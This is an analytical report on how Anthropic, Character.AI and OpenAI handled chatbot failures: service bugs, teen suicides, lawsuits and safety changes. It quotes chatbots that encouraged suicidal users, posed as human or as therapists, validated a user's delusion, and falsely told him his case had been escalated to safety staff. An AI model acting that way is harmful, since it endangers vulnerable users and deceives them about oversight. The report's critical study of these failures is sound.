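Anthropic wrote that the first reports arrived in early August and were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the routine traffic change, but staff had no good system for matching complaints with recent changes and did not immediately see the connection. Reversing the change as a precaution, which recall practice favors, would probably have brought the misrouted share back to around 0.8% within hours.

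InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside engineers stressed how hard it is to run one service on three hardware platforms. That difficulty is a good excuse for having bugs but a weaker one for taking most of August to start looking for them, because Anthropic had chosen to use three platforms and knew that each needed its own adjustments.

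### What Anthropic told its customers

On September 9, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had found and repaired two bugs. According to Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, it had already reported a fault that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. This was probably the corrupted output of August 25 to 28. But customers did not learn about the routing bug, the longest-lasting of the three, until five weeks after it began and several days after the main repair. Under the consumer-product rule, a company that received a complaint on August 5 would have had until August 27 to report it. That rule is for dangerous products, so Anthropic's delay was a much less serious failing than the same delay would be after an injury.

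Anthropic said in its September 9 notice that the routing bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. This may have been true on average over the month, but it gave little idea of the 16% peak or of how many Claude Code users had run into the bug. Anthropic disclosed both figures eight days later.

On September 12, Anthropic promised to publish a postmortem the following week, and it did so on September 17. In it, Anthropic gave dates for each bug, described its own mistakes, including removing the workaround, and admitted that its tests had failed to detect what users reported. It also acknowledged that complaints had begun in early August, the kind of date that OpenAI and xAI had left out of their chronologies. Willison was "really glad" to see so much detail. Kellogg also appreciated it but considered it "the minimum level of transparency."

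Kellogg had a point, since Anthropic gave the share of traffic affected only for the routing bug, so customers could not work out how many of their answers the other two had affected. The report was still the most useful technical account any of these companies had published, because competitors could use it to check their own systems for the same faults.

Anthropic also denied a popular suspicion, writing that it never reduces the quality of its models "due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders can't verify this claim, but its detailed explanation of the bugs makes it more believable.

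### Whether the repairs lasted

Anthropic fixed the three bugs in September 2025. It also began checking new versions for unexpected characters, and promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live service and better tools for investigating complaints.

About six months later, customers complained about three faults that affected Claude Code in March and April 2026. This time the causes were in the product rather than the servers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic could rule out the servers immediately, which suggests that some of its earlier work had helped. But its tests again missed the problems at first, because Anthropic had fixed the earlier bugs without fully correcting the weakness that let them go unnoticed.

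One of the 2026 faults was a deliberate choice. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In internal tests, the lower setting had slightly reduced intelligence and greatly reduced waiting. The company told users about the change inside the program, and reversed it on April 7 after many of them objected. The change didn't contradict the 2025 assurance, which concerned demand and server load, but that assurance was narrower than some customers may have thought, since it still allowed Anthropic to trade quality for speed.

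Anthropic treated customers somewhat better the second time. In the Hacker News discussion of September 2025, a reader complained that the company had offered no credits for the poor service. In April 2026, it reset usage limits for all subscribers, which gave them some extra use of the product. By then, Fortune reported, several users said they had canceled their subscriptions.

### What made these responses easier

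Neither episode involved an alleged death. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists damage to Google's reputation as the main effect of the Gemini pictures. Claude's customers lost time and received faulty code.

Google could pause Gemini's pictures of people without cutting off many users who depended on them, because the feature was only three weeks old. Suspending a companion chatbot may abruptly end conversations that a lonely or suicidal user relies on, so a company has to plan how to suspend it safely. Anthropic could admit that its tests had failed without giving a bereaved family's lawyers evidence to use against it.

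Anthropic's bugs were also unusually easy for the company to discuss publicly. A routing error reflects less badly on a company than a decision to release a model because it kept people coming back. Anthropic could also explain its bugs without disclosing anyone's conversations, whereas a full account of how a chatbot treated someone who later died would have to draw on that person's most private messages.

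## Character.AI and the lawsuits over harm to minors

Character.AI is an app and website where people talk with chatbots that play characters, such as a fictional queen, a celebrity or a therapist. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in November 2021 and opened the site to the public in September 2022. Its characters are companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal or emotional conversation.

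In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old user who had died by suicide sued Character.AI. The company immediately announced new safeguards, but it let users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters for another 13 months. It settled with several families in January 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October. No jury decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Much of what the public knows about the company's conduct comes from plaintiffs' allegations, which are weaker evidence than an admission or a court's finding.

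### The warning from Belgium

In late March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. The man, a father of two, had grown very anxious about climate change. In chat logs the newspaper reviewed, he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would save the planet. When he voiced suicidal thoughts, the chatbot replied, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise," according to The Markup (2023).

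The man's widow was convinced that he would still be alive without the chatbot Eliza. Nobody can confirm that, since he was already in distress when the conversations began. But the logs do show the chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, whatever else contributed to his death.

Chai Research, the startup that made the app, reacted quickly. William Beauchamp, a cofounder, told reporters for Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) that staff had worked around the clock to display a supportive message beneath unsafe conversations. But the reporters could still get dangerous answers about suicide by asking for them directly. Another cofounder, Thomas Rianlan, was unusually frank about Chai's role. He said it would be inaccurate to blame the open-source model that Chai had started from, because Chai had tuned it to be more emotional, fun and engaging.

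In Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*, Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, called the death "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously." After that, any company selling emotional conversation had good reason to test what its characters told suicidal users. Character.AI launched its mobile app about two months later.

### How the characters worked

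Users create a character by filling in a short form with a name, a tagline, a description, a greeting and a "definition," which is often a sample of dialogue. The software gives this text to the company's language model as context, much like a system prompt, and the model writes what the character might say next. Creators cannot read other users' conversations with their characters, so only the company could check how a character behaved.

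Megan Garcia, a mother who sued Character.AI in 2024, argued that the company was responsible for what its characters wrote. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) alleges that the greeting is the only line a character's creator writes word for word, and that a character could act sexually toward users even if its creator had told it not to.

Garcia's case was mainly about design. She alleged that characters stuttered, said "Uhm," displayed the dots that usually mean a person is typing, and often insisted that they were human. Some claimed to be licensed therapists. The app did not verify ages or let users exclude indecent content. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) added that the characters constantly validated children's emotions, remembered what the children had confided, and encouraged long conversations. She said the industry had concluded that "children's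 emotional dependence means market dominance."

These features can reinforce each other. Bing Chat had already shown that a model tends to continue in the tone of the conversation. If a character has professed love to a teenager for months, its next message is most likely another profession of love, which gives the teenager more reason to come back. Blocking one bad answer does not end that relationship.

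The complaint also alleged that Character.AI's real aim was to collect children's conversations as training data. Garcia inferred this from the company's finances, estimating that it had 139,000 subscribers paying $9.99 a month, or about $1.4 million in total, against monthly operating costs of $30 million. She may be right, but many startups lose money while they grow, so these figures alone don't show that the company was seeking children's data.

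The product also has a reasonable defense. Many people enjoy role-play, and a character that keeps saying it is software makes for poor fiction. Novelists also give their characters human traits, such as stutters and love affairs. But the company offered this fiction to children, in private, with a character that replied at any hour. According to the complaint, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds until August 2024.

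Some of the chatbot behavior that followed was therefore not anomalous. For example, a character that declared its love was behaving roughly as the product allowed. Sexual conversations with minors were different, because Character.AI later said it wanted to steer its model away from suggestive content for teenagers.

### Sewell Setzer and the first lawsuit

The following account comes from Garcia's allegations. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in Florida on April 14, 2023, about two weeks after the Belgian report. He became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, from *Game of Thrones*, and had sexual conversations with characters. He withdrew from his family and quit his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and attributed his troubles to social media.

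Sewell's parents took away his phone on February 23, 2024. He found it five days later, on the day he died, and wrote to the character that he would "come home" to her. When he asked what she would say if he could come home right now, the chatbot answered, "... please do my sweet king."

These messages are strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't establish how much it contributed to his death. Suicide usually has several causes, and a jury would have had to weigh his diagnoses and the other events in his life.

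The last exchange also shows that a filter for dangerous words would not have been enough, because none of its messages mentions suicide. Garcia alleged that characters had made remarks about suicide in earlier conversations. A filter that read only the latest message could not have flagged "come home" as a possible reference to suicide, but a safeguard that carried warning signs over from earlier conversations might have.

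Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google on October 22, 2024. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) describes the suit as concerning a boy's dependence on the characters as well as his death.

### What the companies allegedly knew

Garcia alleged that the founders knew the technology was risky because Google had told them. While they worked there, Google declined to release their chatbots, citing its standards for safety and fairness. Google researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The founders then left Google, and the complaint quotes Shazeer as wanting to "maximally accelerate" the technology. In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's model and rehired both founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

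Press reports from before the lawsuit support much of this history, which strongly suggests that the founders had considered the dangers. But Google's objections were general and do not show that anyone at either company knew of a particular suicidal user. Google responded that it had not made or distributed the app and had only invested in Character.AI and supplied computing services.

The complaint's footnotes cite a more specific warning, a June 2024 article on an Australian news site about young people who were "extremely addicted" to Character.AI. The article appeared four months before the lawsuit, and a company taking ordinary care to check its press coverage would have found it. According to Garcia, the company stopped marketing the app as appropriate for children under 13 around August 2024. This suggests that someone had reconsidered the risk, though the company announced its main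 safeguards only when she sued.

### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. The court's *Order* (2025) let most of it proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the court ruled on legal questions but did not find that Character.AI had harmed anyone.

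Character.AI relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that its characters' words were speech and that users had a right to receive them. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage." The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Constitution protects, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anyone's ideas. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person who leaves a decision to an AI tool is still expressing a choice.

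Conway left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and the company could have raised the question again with better arguments.

Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, because Garcia's strict liability claims applied only to products. US courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. One appeals court had rejected strict liability claims over films and video games that had allegedly led a consumer to kill. Conway held that Character.AI was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than from the ideas expressed in it. A Florida court had reasoned similarly about Lyft's app after a crash in which it had allegedly distracted the driver.

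This distinction is easier to apply to an age check than to a chatbot's manner of speaking. A character's "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of the text. Conway counted human mannerisms among the alleged design defects, but another court could reasonably disagree.

On negligence, Conway ruled that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. Garcia could also pursue her claim that the company had failed to warn parents, and her claims that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped distribute it. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

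### Texas and the later suits

On December 9, 2024, families in Texas sued Character.AI over alleged harm to two children. They alleged that the app had caused a 17-year-old boy's depression and self-harm and had alienated him from his family and church, according to RetailWire. They also alleged that a chatbot had hinted that killing his parents would be acceptable, and that the app had "manipulated and abused" an 11-year-old. They asked a judge to shut the platform down until the company fixed it.

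More families sued Character.AI in September 2025, when others were also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Washington Post reported on a suit by the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. If their allegations are true, the danger existed before his death, though this doesn't show that the company knew about it.

State governments made similar accusations. In an October 2026 court notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general alleged that the company had marketed its app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks."

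### The safety changes

| Date | Deaths, lawsuits and inquiries | Changes to Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | La Libre reports the Belgian death linked to Chai | |
| November 2023 | Juliana Peralta dies | |
| February 28, 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies | |
| About August 2024 | | The app's rating no longer describes it as suitable for 12-year-olds |
| October 22–23, 2024 | Garcia sues | Suicide-hotline pop-up, changed models for minors, reminders that characters are not real, and a notice after an hour |
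| December 9, 2024 | Texas families sue | |
| December 12, 2024 | | A separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | | Activity reports for parents |
| September 2025 | More families sue, and the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into seven companies | |
| October 29, 2025 | | A two-hour limit for under-18s |
| November 25, 2025 | | No more open-ended chat for under-18s |

Two of the largest sets of changes came within days of a lawsuit. Character.AI may already have been working on them, but the dates suggest that litigation at least determined when it released them.

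Character.AI could have introduced most of the October 2024 measures much earlier. A reminder that a character is not a person, a notice after an hour and a hotline message need only ordinary software, not a new model. Chai added a similar message soon after the Belgian death, so Character.AI could have had one before Sewell became attached to the app.

The separate model for teenagers took more work, but the company said it had developed it "in the past month," according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). If a month was enough in late 2024, it would probably have been enough in the spring, after Sewell's death. The teen model depended on users giving their real ages. A spokesperson told CBS News that users reported their own ages, although the site stopped people from trying again after they failed its age check.

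Gülen (2024), in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*, noted that parents still could not see how their children used the app. Parents did not get reports until March 2025, and these listed the time a teenager had spent and the characters they talked to most, but not what they discussed. The teenager also had to add the parent's email address first, which a child who was hiding the app, as Sewell apparently was, would have had no reason to do.

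### Whether the changes worked

Reporters at Futurism tested the early measures by trying characters that focused on suicide. They found that the hotline message "rarely appeared," even when they urgently declared an intention to die. The results had hardly changed weeks later. The reporters deliberately picked the worst characters, so their results don't describe the whole site, though a suicidal teenager might well pick the same ones.

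A later risk assessment by Common Sense Media found that the company had removed certain characters after press reports, but similar ones were easy to find. Removing characters one at a time was unlikely to work because any user could create another in minutes. The group concluded that companion chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to minors and that nobody under 18 should use them.

The company adopted much the same policy in October 2025. According to The Record, it cited regulators' questions about the content teenagers might see and about how open-ended chat in general might affect them, even if its content controls worked perfectly. The company thus acknowledged the possibility, central to Garcia's case, that a teenager's relationship with a chatbot could be harmful, and not only its individual answers, but it did not admit that its characters had hurt anyone.

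The company also gave four weeks' notice to avoid cutting off attached teenagers overnight. In the meantime, it limited teenagers to two hours (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*).

Child-safety advocates welcomed the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify minors. Character.AI planned to combine its own age-estimation methods with tools from Persona, an identity-checking company.

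Suppose a hypothetical service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, and 40,000 of those minors gave an adult's birth date. A ban based on stated ages would immediately cover the other 60,000. Age-estimation software that detected 80% of the remaining minors would find another 32,000, but if it also mistook 2% of the 900,000 adults for minors, it would flag 18,000 adults and might ask them for identification. Age estimation is therefore difficult and intrusive, which helps explain why it took time, but not why Character.AI waited until November 2025 to stop open-ended chat for teenagers who had given their real age.

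### The settlements

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. The companies paid an undisclosed amount, according to Futurism reporter Harrison Dupré. The families may have been glad to avoid a trial that they could have lost and that would have exposed their children's private messages.

Because of the settlements, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused a death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's rulings on speech and products. Other judges are free to reject those rulings. Garcia's allegations about what Google knew were never tested at trial, where her lawyers could have questioned its staff under oath in public.

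### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) also cited the high cost of the business. The lawsuits surely hurt the company, but they probably weren't the only cause. If the estimates in Garcia's complaint were right, subscriptions had covered less than 5% of operating costs two years earlier.

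The company then put its platform up for sale, along with the conversations of more than 21 million US accounts. About 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors, and the real number may be higher because some children lie about their age. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when the company selected it. The bidder's $10 million offer included no limits on how it could use the data.

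Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying the company had promised users that it would never sell their data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Consumer groups testing the site had received a similar promise from a character posing as a therapist: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes this promise from the states' court filing.

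The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required it to disclose the name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

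In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that no accounts or data of under-18 users would go to the buyer. The concession is significant but may leave gaps. The transferred data could still include children who registered as adults and users who confided in a character at 15 but have since turned 18. The states had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote as minors, but the announcement did not address those chats.

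### Speed, candor and adequacy

Character.AI responded more quickly to lawsuits than to risk. It expressed condolences and announced safeguards within about a day of Garcia's complaint, but its first major safeguards came almost 19 months after the Belgian report. It ended open-ended chat for minors, the measure that best matched the danger, 399 days after Garcia sued. The company may not have known about Sewell's death before the suit, but it could still have tested how its characters treated suicidal children.

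Character.AI was not very candid. It wrote on X that it was "heartbroken" by a user's death, but its safety announcement did not mention the case, TechRadar noted. It has not published an incident review explaining what its characters told vulnerable users, what complaints it had received or how often its hotline message appeared. It had good reason to keep Sewell's conversations private, and its lawyers would have resisted any statement about the cause of his death, but it could still have published overall figures or independent tests of its safeguards.

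The early changes were inadequate, because outsiders could easily find conversations in which they failed. The 2025 ban was much better, although its success depends on identifying children who lie about their age. The company also did too little to warn people who were already attached to its characters. According to the complaint, it had emailed Sewell in January 2024 to promote its new voice feature. It could have used the same mailing list to warn users that some teenagers were becoming dangerously dependent on the app, and to ask them to tell their parents.

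## OpenAI and the lawsuits over suicides and delusions

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. The same day, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By December 2026, the company faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California's state courts and suits by nine states.

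No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, and rulings so far have mostly dealt with procedure. Much of the evidence consists of allegations by people seeking damages from OpenAI, but the company has admitted some important facts, and current and former employees have described others to reporters.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI let other companies build products on its language model. One of these products was Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users fell in love with their Replikas, and that some wrote on forums that they needed the chatbots to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

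Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of Krueger's colleagues also thought Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

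| Date | What OpenAI learned, or could have learned | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Distressed people relied on its model, which sometimes gave them dangerous answers | Accounts of people who worked there |
| February 2023 | Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, went wrong in long conversations | Microsoft's admission |
| Fall 2024 | The heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst outcomes on average | OpenAI's study with MIT |
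| December 2024 to April 2025 | Software flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm | Allegation |
| March 2025 | Users emailed executives about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT | An OpenAI executive's account |
| April 2025 | Staff thought a new version of GPT-4o was too eager to validate users | Employees' accounts, partly admitted by OpenAI |
| Mid-2025 | Allan Brooks tried to report his own delusion | Brooks's records and a former employee's analysis |

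The MIT study grew out of a voice feature that OpenAI introduced in May 2024. Outside testers had thanked the humanlike voice more often than they thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. The researchers found no link between the voice and unhappiness, but they did find one between heavy use and unhappiness. Heavy users' conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. Whatever the reason for the link, OpenAI now had grounds to check how ChatGPT responded to these users.

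Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many emails from people who believed that ChatGPT had a unique understanding of them and was revealing cosmic secrets. Altman had several senior colleagues investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar."

The writers were presumably delighted with ChatGPT, and they did not complain of injury. But grandiose beliefs can be a sign of mania or psychosis, so the obvious next step was to find out how many other users were having such conversations.

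OpenAI was poorly equipped to do that. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Both this monitoring and the safety tests that failed to stop the sycophantic April update focused on users who might harm others, and largely overlooked the harm ChatGPT might do to its users.

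### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. In December he told it that he found the thought of suicide calming. Over the next four months, according to the *First Amended Complaint* that the Raines' law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, ChatGPT answered his questions about methods, even after he described several attempts. It told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to discover his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden, and it also offered to help him write a note to his parents. He died on April 11, 2025.

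The complaint quotes these exchanges at length. OpenAI has objected that the excerpts lack context but has not called them fake, so they are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. It is much harder to determine whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT.

Adam died two weeks before the update that made ChatGPT notorious for flattery reached users, so that update cannot explain his death. His conversations about suicide also began before the milder update of late March, so if the allegations are right, the fault predated both updates.

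### What the automated scores show

OpenAI's moderation software scores messages and pictures in several categories, including self-harm. The complaint alleges that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April.

A score describes the content of a message, not the probability that the writer will attempt suicide, and it doesn't show that any employee read the message. The scores can also be badly wrong. The last photograph Adam sent showed preparations for his death, yet according to the complaint it scored 0% for self-harm.

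But repeated high scores are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose the software wrongly gives one ordinary message in 10,000 a score above 90%. A user who sent 10,000 ordinary messages would get about one such score by chance, not 23. A psychology student or a grieving relative might still get that many, so someone would have to read the conversation before drawing a conclusion.

OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Human review of all of them, at five minutes each, would take 2,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI could have started with accounts that had many high scores, or had software respond without human review, for example by refusing to discuss suicide methods for the rest of the conversation. The complaint points out that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted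 books.

The Raines' lawyers infer from the scores that OpenAI followed Adam's crisis in real time. That fits poorly with Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account, unless the software produced scores that nobody was assigned to check. The lawyers also don't explain in the complaint how they obtained the scores. If they ran Adam's messages through OpenAI's software after his death, the scores would show what the company could have detected but not what it had recorded.

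Either way, the scores are relevant to notice, which includes what a company would have learned by checking its complaints with ordinary care. A company that already scores messages for self-harm can't easily argue that it had no way to find users in danger, although private conversations are not complaints and users have good reason not to want staff reading them.

The complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChatGPT tends to write longer messages than its users. Some of the mentions may also have been attempts to help, since a referral to a suicide hotline usually contains the word.

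### Did OpenAI loosen its rules on self-harm?

In the amended complaint, the Raines also accused OpenAI of deliberately weakening its rules on self-harm twice before Adam died. They quoted the company's guidelines, including its Model Spec.

| Start date | Rule | Limits that the complaint plays down |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, for example with "I can't answer that" | The definition covered kinds of content and did not clearly forbid all talk of suicidal feelings |
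| May 8, 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood," offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" | ChatGPT still had to refuse requests for help with self-harm |
| February 12, 2025 | Take "extra care in risky situations," with self-harm no longer on the list of disallowed content | ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

The wording of these rules is documented, but the Raines' explanation that OpenAI changed them to keep people talking is an allegation. OpenAI could have had a better reason, since someone who discloses suicidal thoughts and receives "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and stop asking for help.

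But telling a chatbot to stay in the conversation is safe only if the chatbot keeps behaving well. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards could weaken as conversations grew longer, so this instruction could keep a suicidal user talking to ChatGPT when it was least reliable. This is the amended complaint's best argument, and it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended an alternative to refusing outright or continuing the conversation indefinitely. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would immediately say that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to a crisis line.

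The Raines say that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, after the February change. The timing suggests that the change may have contributed, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more under any rules. ChatGPT's alleged answers also broke all three versions of the rules, which suggests that OpenAI had trouble both choosing rules and getting the model to follow them.

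OpenAI's tests may have hidden that trouble. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with single questions, the model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time. On a newer test with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%. The two tests used different questions, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI published the lower figure itself in the GPT-5 system card of August 7, 2025, 19 days before the Raines sued, but almost four months after Adam's death and 15 months after GPT-4o's release.

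### OpenAI's defense

In November 2025, OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint and denied that it had caused Adam's death. It wrote that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. He had told the chatbot that people in his life had ignored his repeated requests for help, and that he had increased his dose of a medication that he said made him suicidal. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

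OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protective measures. The terms also told users not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI said that if ChatGPT had contributed to the death, it was because of "misuse" and "improper use." The company said it had tested GPT-4o on mental health before release. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

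The risk factors are a serious argument about causation. The complaint itself quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But ChatGPT allegedly had that information when it answered him, so his history was also a reason for greater care.

The 100 referrals also show that the safeguards worked some of the time. Both sides seem to agree that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested getting help and then kept talking. A counselor who gave advice on suicide methods would not have done the job well, even if they had also recommended a hotline 100 times.

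The argument about terms of use is the weakest, because a company can't reasonably expect a contract to stop a suicidal teenager when its product fails to protect him. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded the boy's age and that the chatbot had suggested the pretext he used to get around its refusals.

### Allan Brooks and the reporting channel

ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian, that he had discovered a dangerous new kind of mathematics. OpenAI's monitoring missed the problem, and Brooks later tried to report it himself.

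Brooks first told ChatGPT that he needed to report the conversation to OpenAI. It answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and repeatedly assured him that it had alerted the safety teams. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, later analyzed the transcript, and the company confirmed to him that ChatGPT could not file such reports. When Brooks contacted customer support directly, he received several automated messages before he reached a person, according to Zeff's article in TechCrunch.

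This was a serious failure of the reporting channel. A false assurance is worse than no answer, because users who believe the safety team already has their case have no reason to write again. Brooks persisted, but someone still caught in a delusion might not have.

OpenAI could also have found the conversation without Brooks's help. It had developed classifiers with MIT to study emotional well-being in chats, and released them in March 2025. Adler ran some of them on 200 messages from the transcript. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. OpenAI had these tools two months before Brooks's crisis and could have tested whether they worked well on millions of ordinary users, which Adler's results don't show.

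### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had acknowledged the safety problems before the Raines sued, so their lawyers were unfair to write that it had not. In its May postmortem, the company admitted that the April update had validated doubts and fueled anger. On August 4, it wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Three days later, it replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating.

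OpenAI went further in its August 26 post, admitting that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. Microsoft had issued a similar warning about Bing two and a half years earlier, and the Bing episode had started a discussion inside OpenAI about how models might manipulate people.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering and to introduce parental controls within a month. OpenAI launched the controls on September 29.

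The amended complaint says these controls did not alert parents when a child discussed suicide. That appears to be wrong, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that parents could get alerts if a child indicated plans for self-harm. The complaint is right that the controls were optional and that parents had to find and turn them on. The complaint also cites a Washington Post reporter who got around them within minutes. Adam's parents learned what he had been discussing only after his death, and parents in their position might never have thought to turn on the controls.

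On May 7, 2026, OpenAI added a feature that lets adults who use ChatGPT name a friend, relative or caregiver as a contact. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company may notify that person if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. This is a sensible way to reach someone who is too ill to heed a warning, and users choose the contact themselves. But they have to sign up before a crisis, and the most isolated may have nobody to name.

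### How many users are at risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of possible psychosis or mania in a given week, or 560,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the three groups may overlap.

The safety team calculated these figures from a statistical sample of conversations after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The figures therefore cover the months after the safer model arrived, not the spring, when Adam died and Brooks became deluded. They also depend on how OpenAI defined each sign and how well its software detected it.

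The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. About one US adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so some users of any chatbot would mention such thoughts. Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died was even rougher, because he multiplied the number of suicides worldwide by the share of people who use ChatGPT.

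Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI's estimates might also understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Most of these people will never have a crisis, but they are the ones most likely to be hurt by a chatbot that validates everything.

OpenAI was still candid in publishing the numbers. It had no legal duty to do so, and the numbers gave outsiders a rough idea of how many people a weak safeguard could affect.

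### Whether the changes worked

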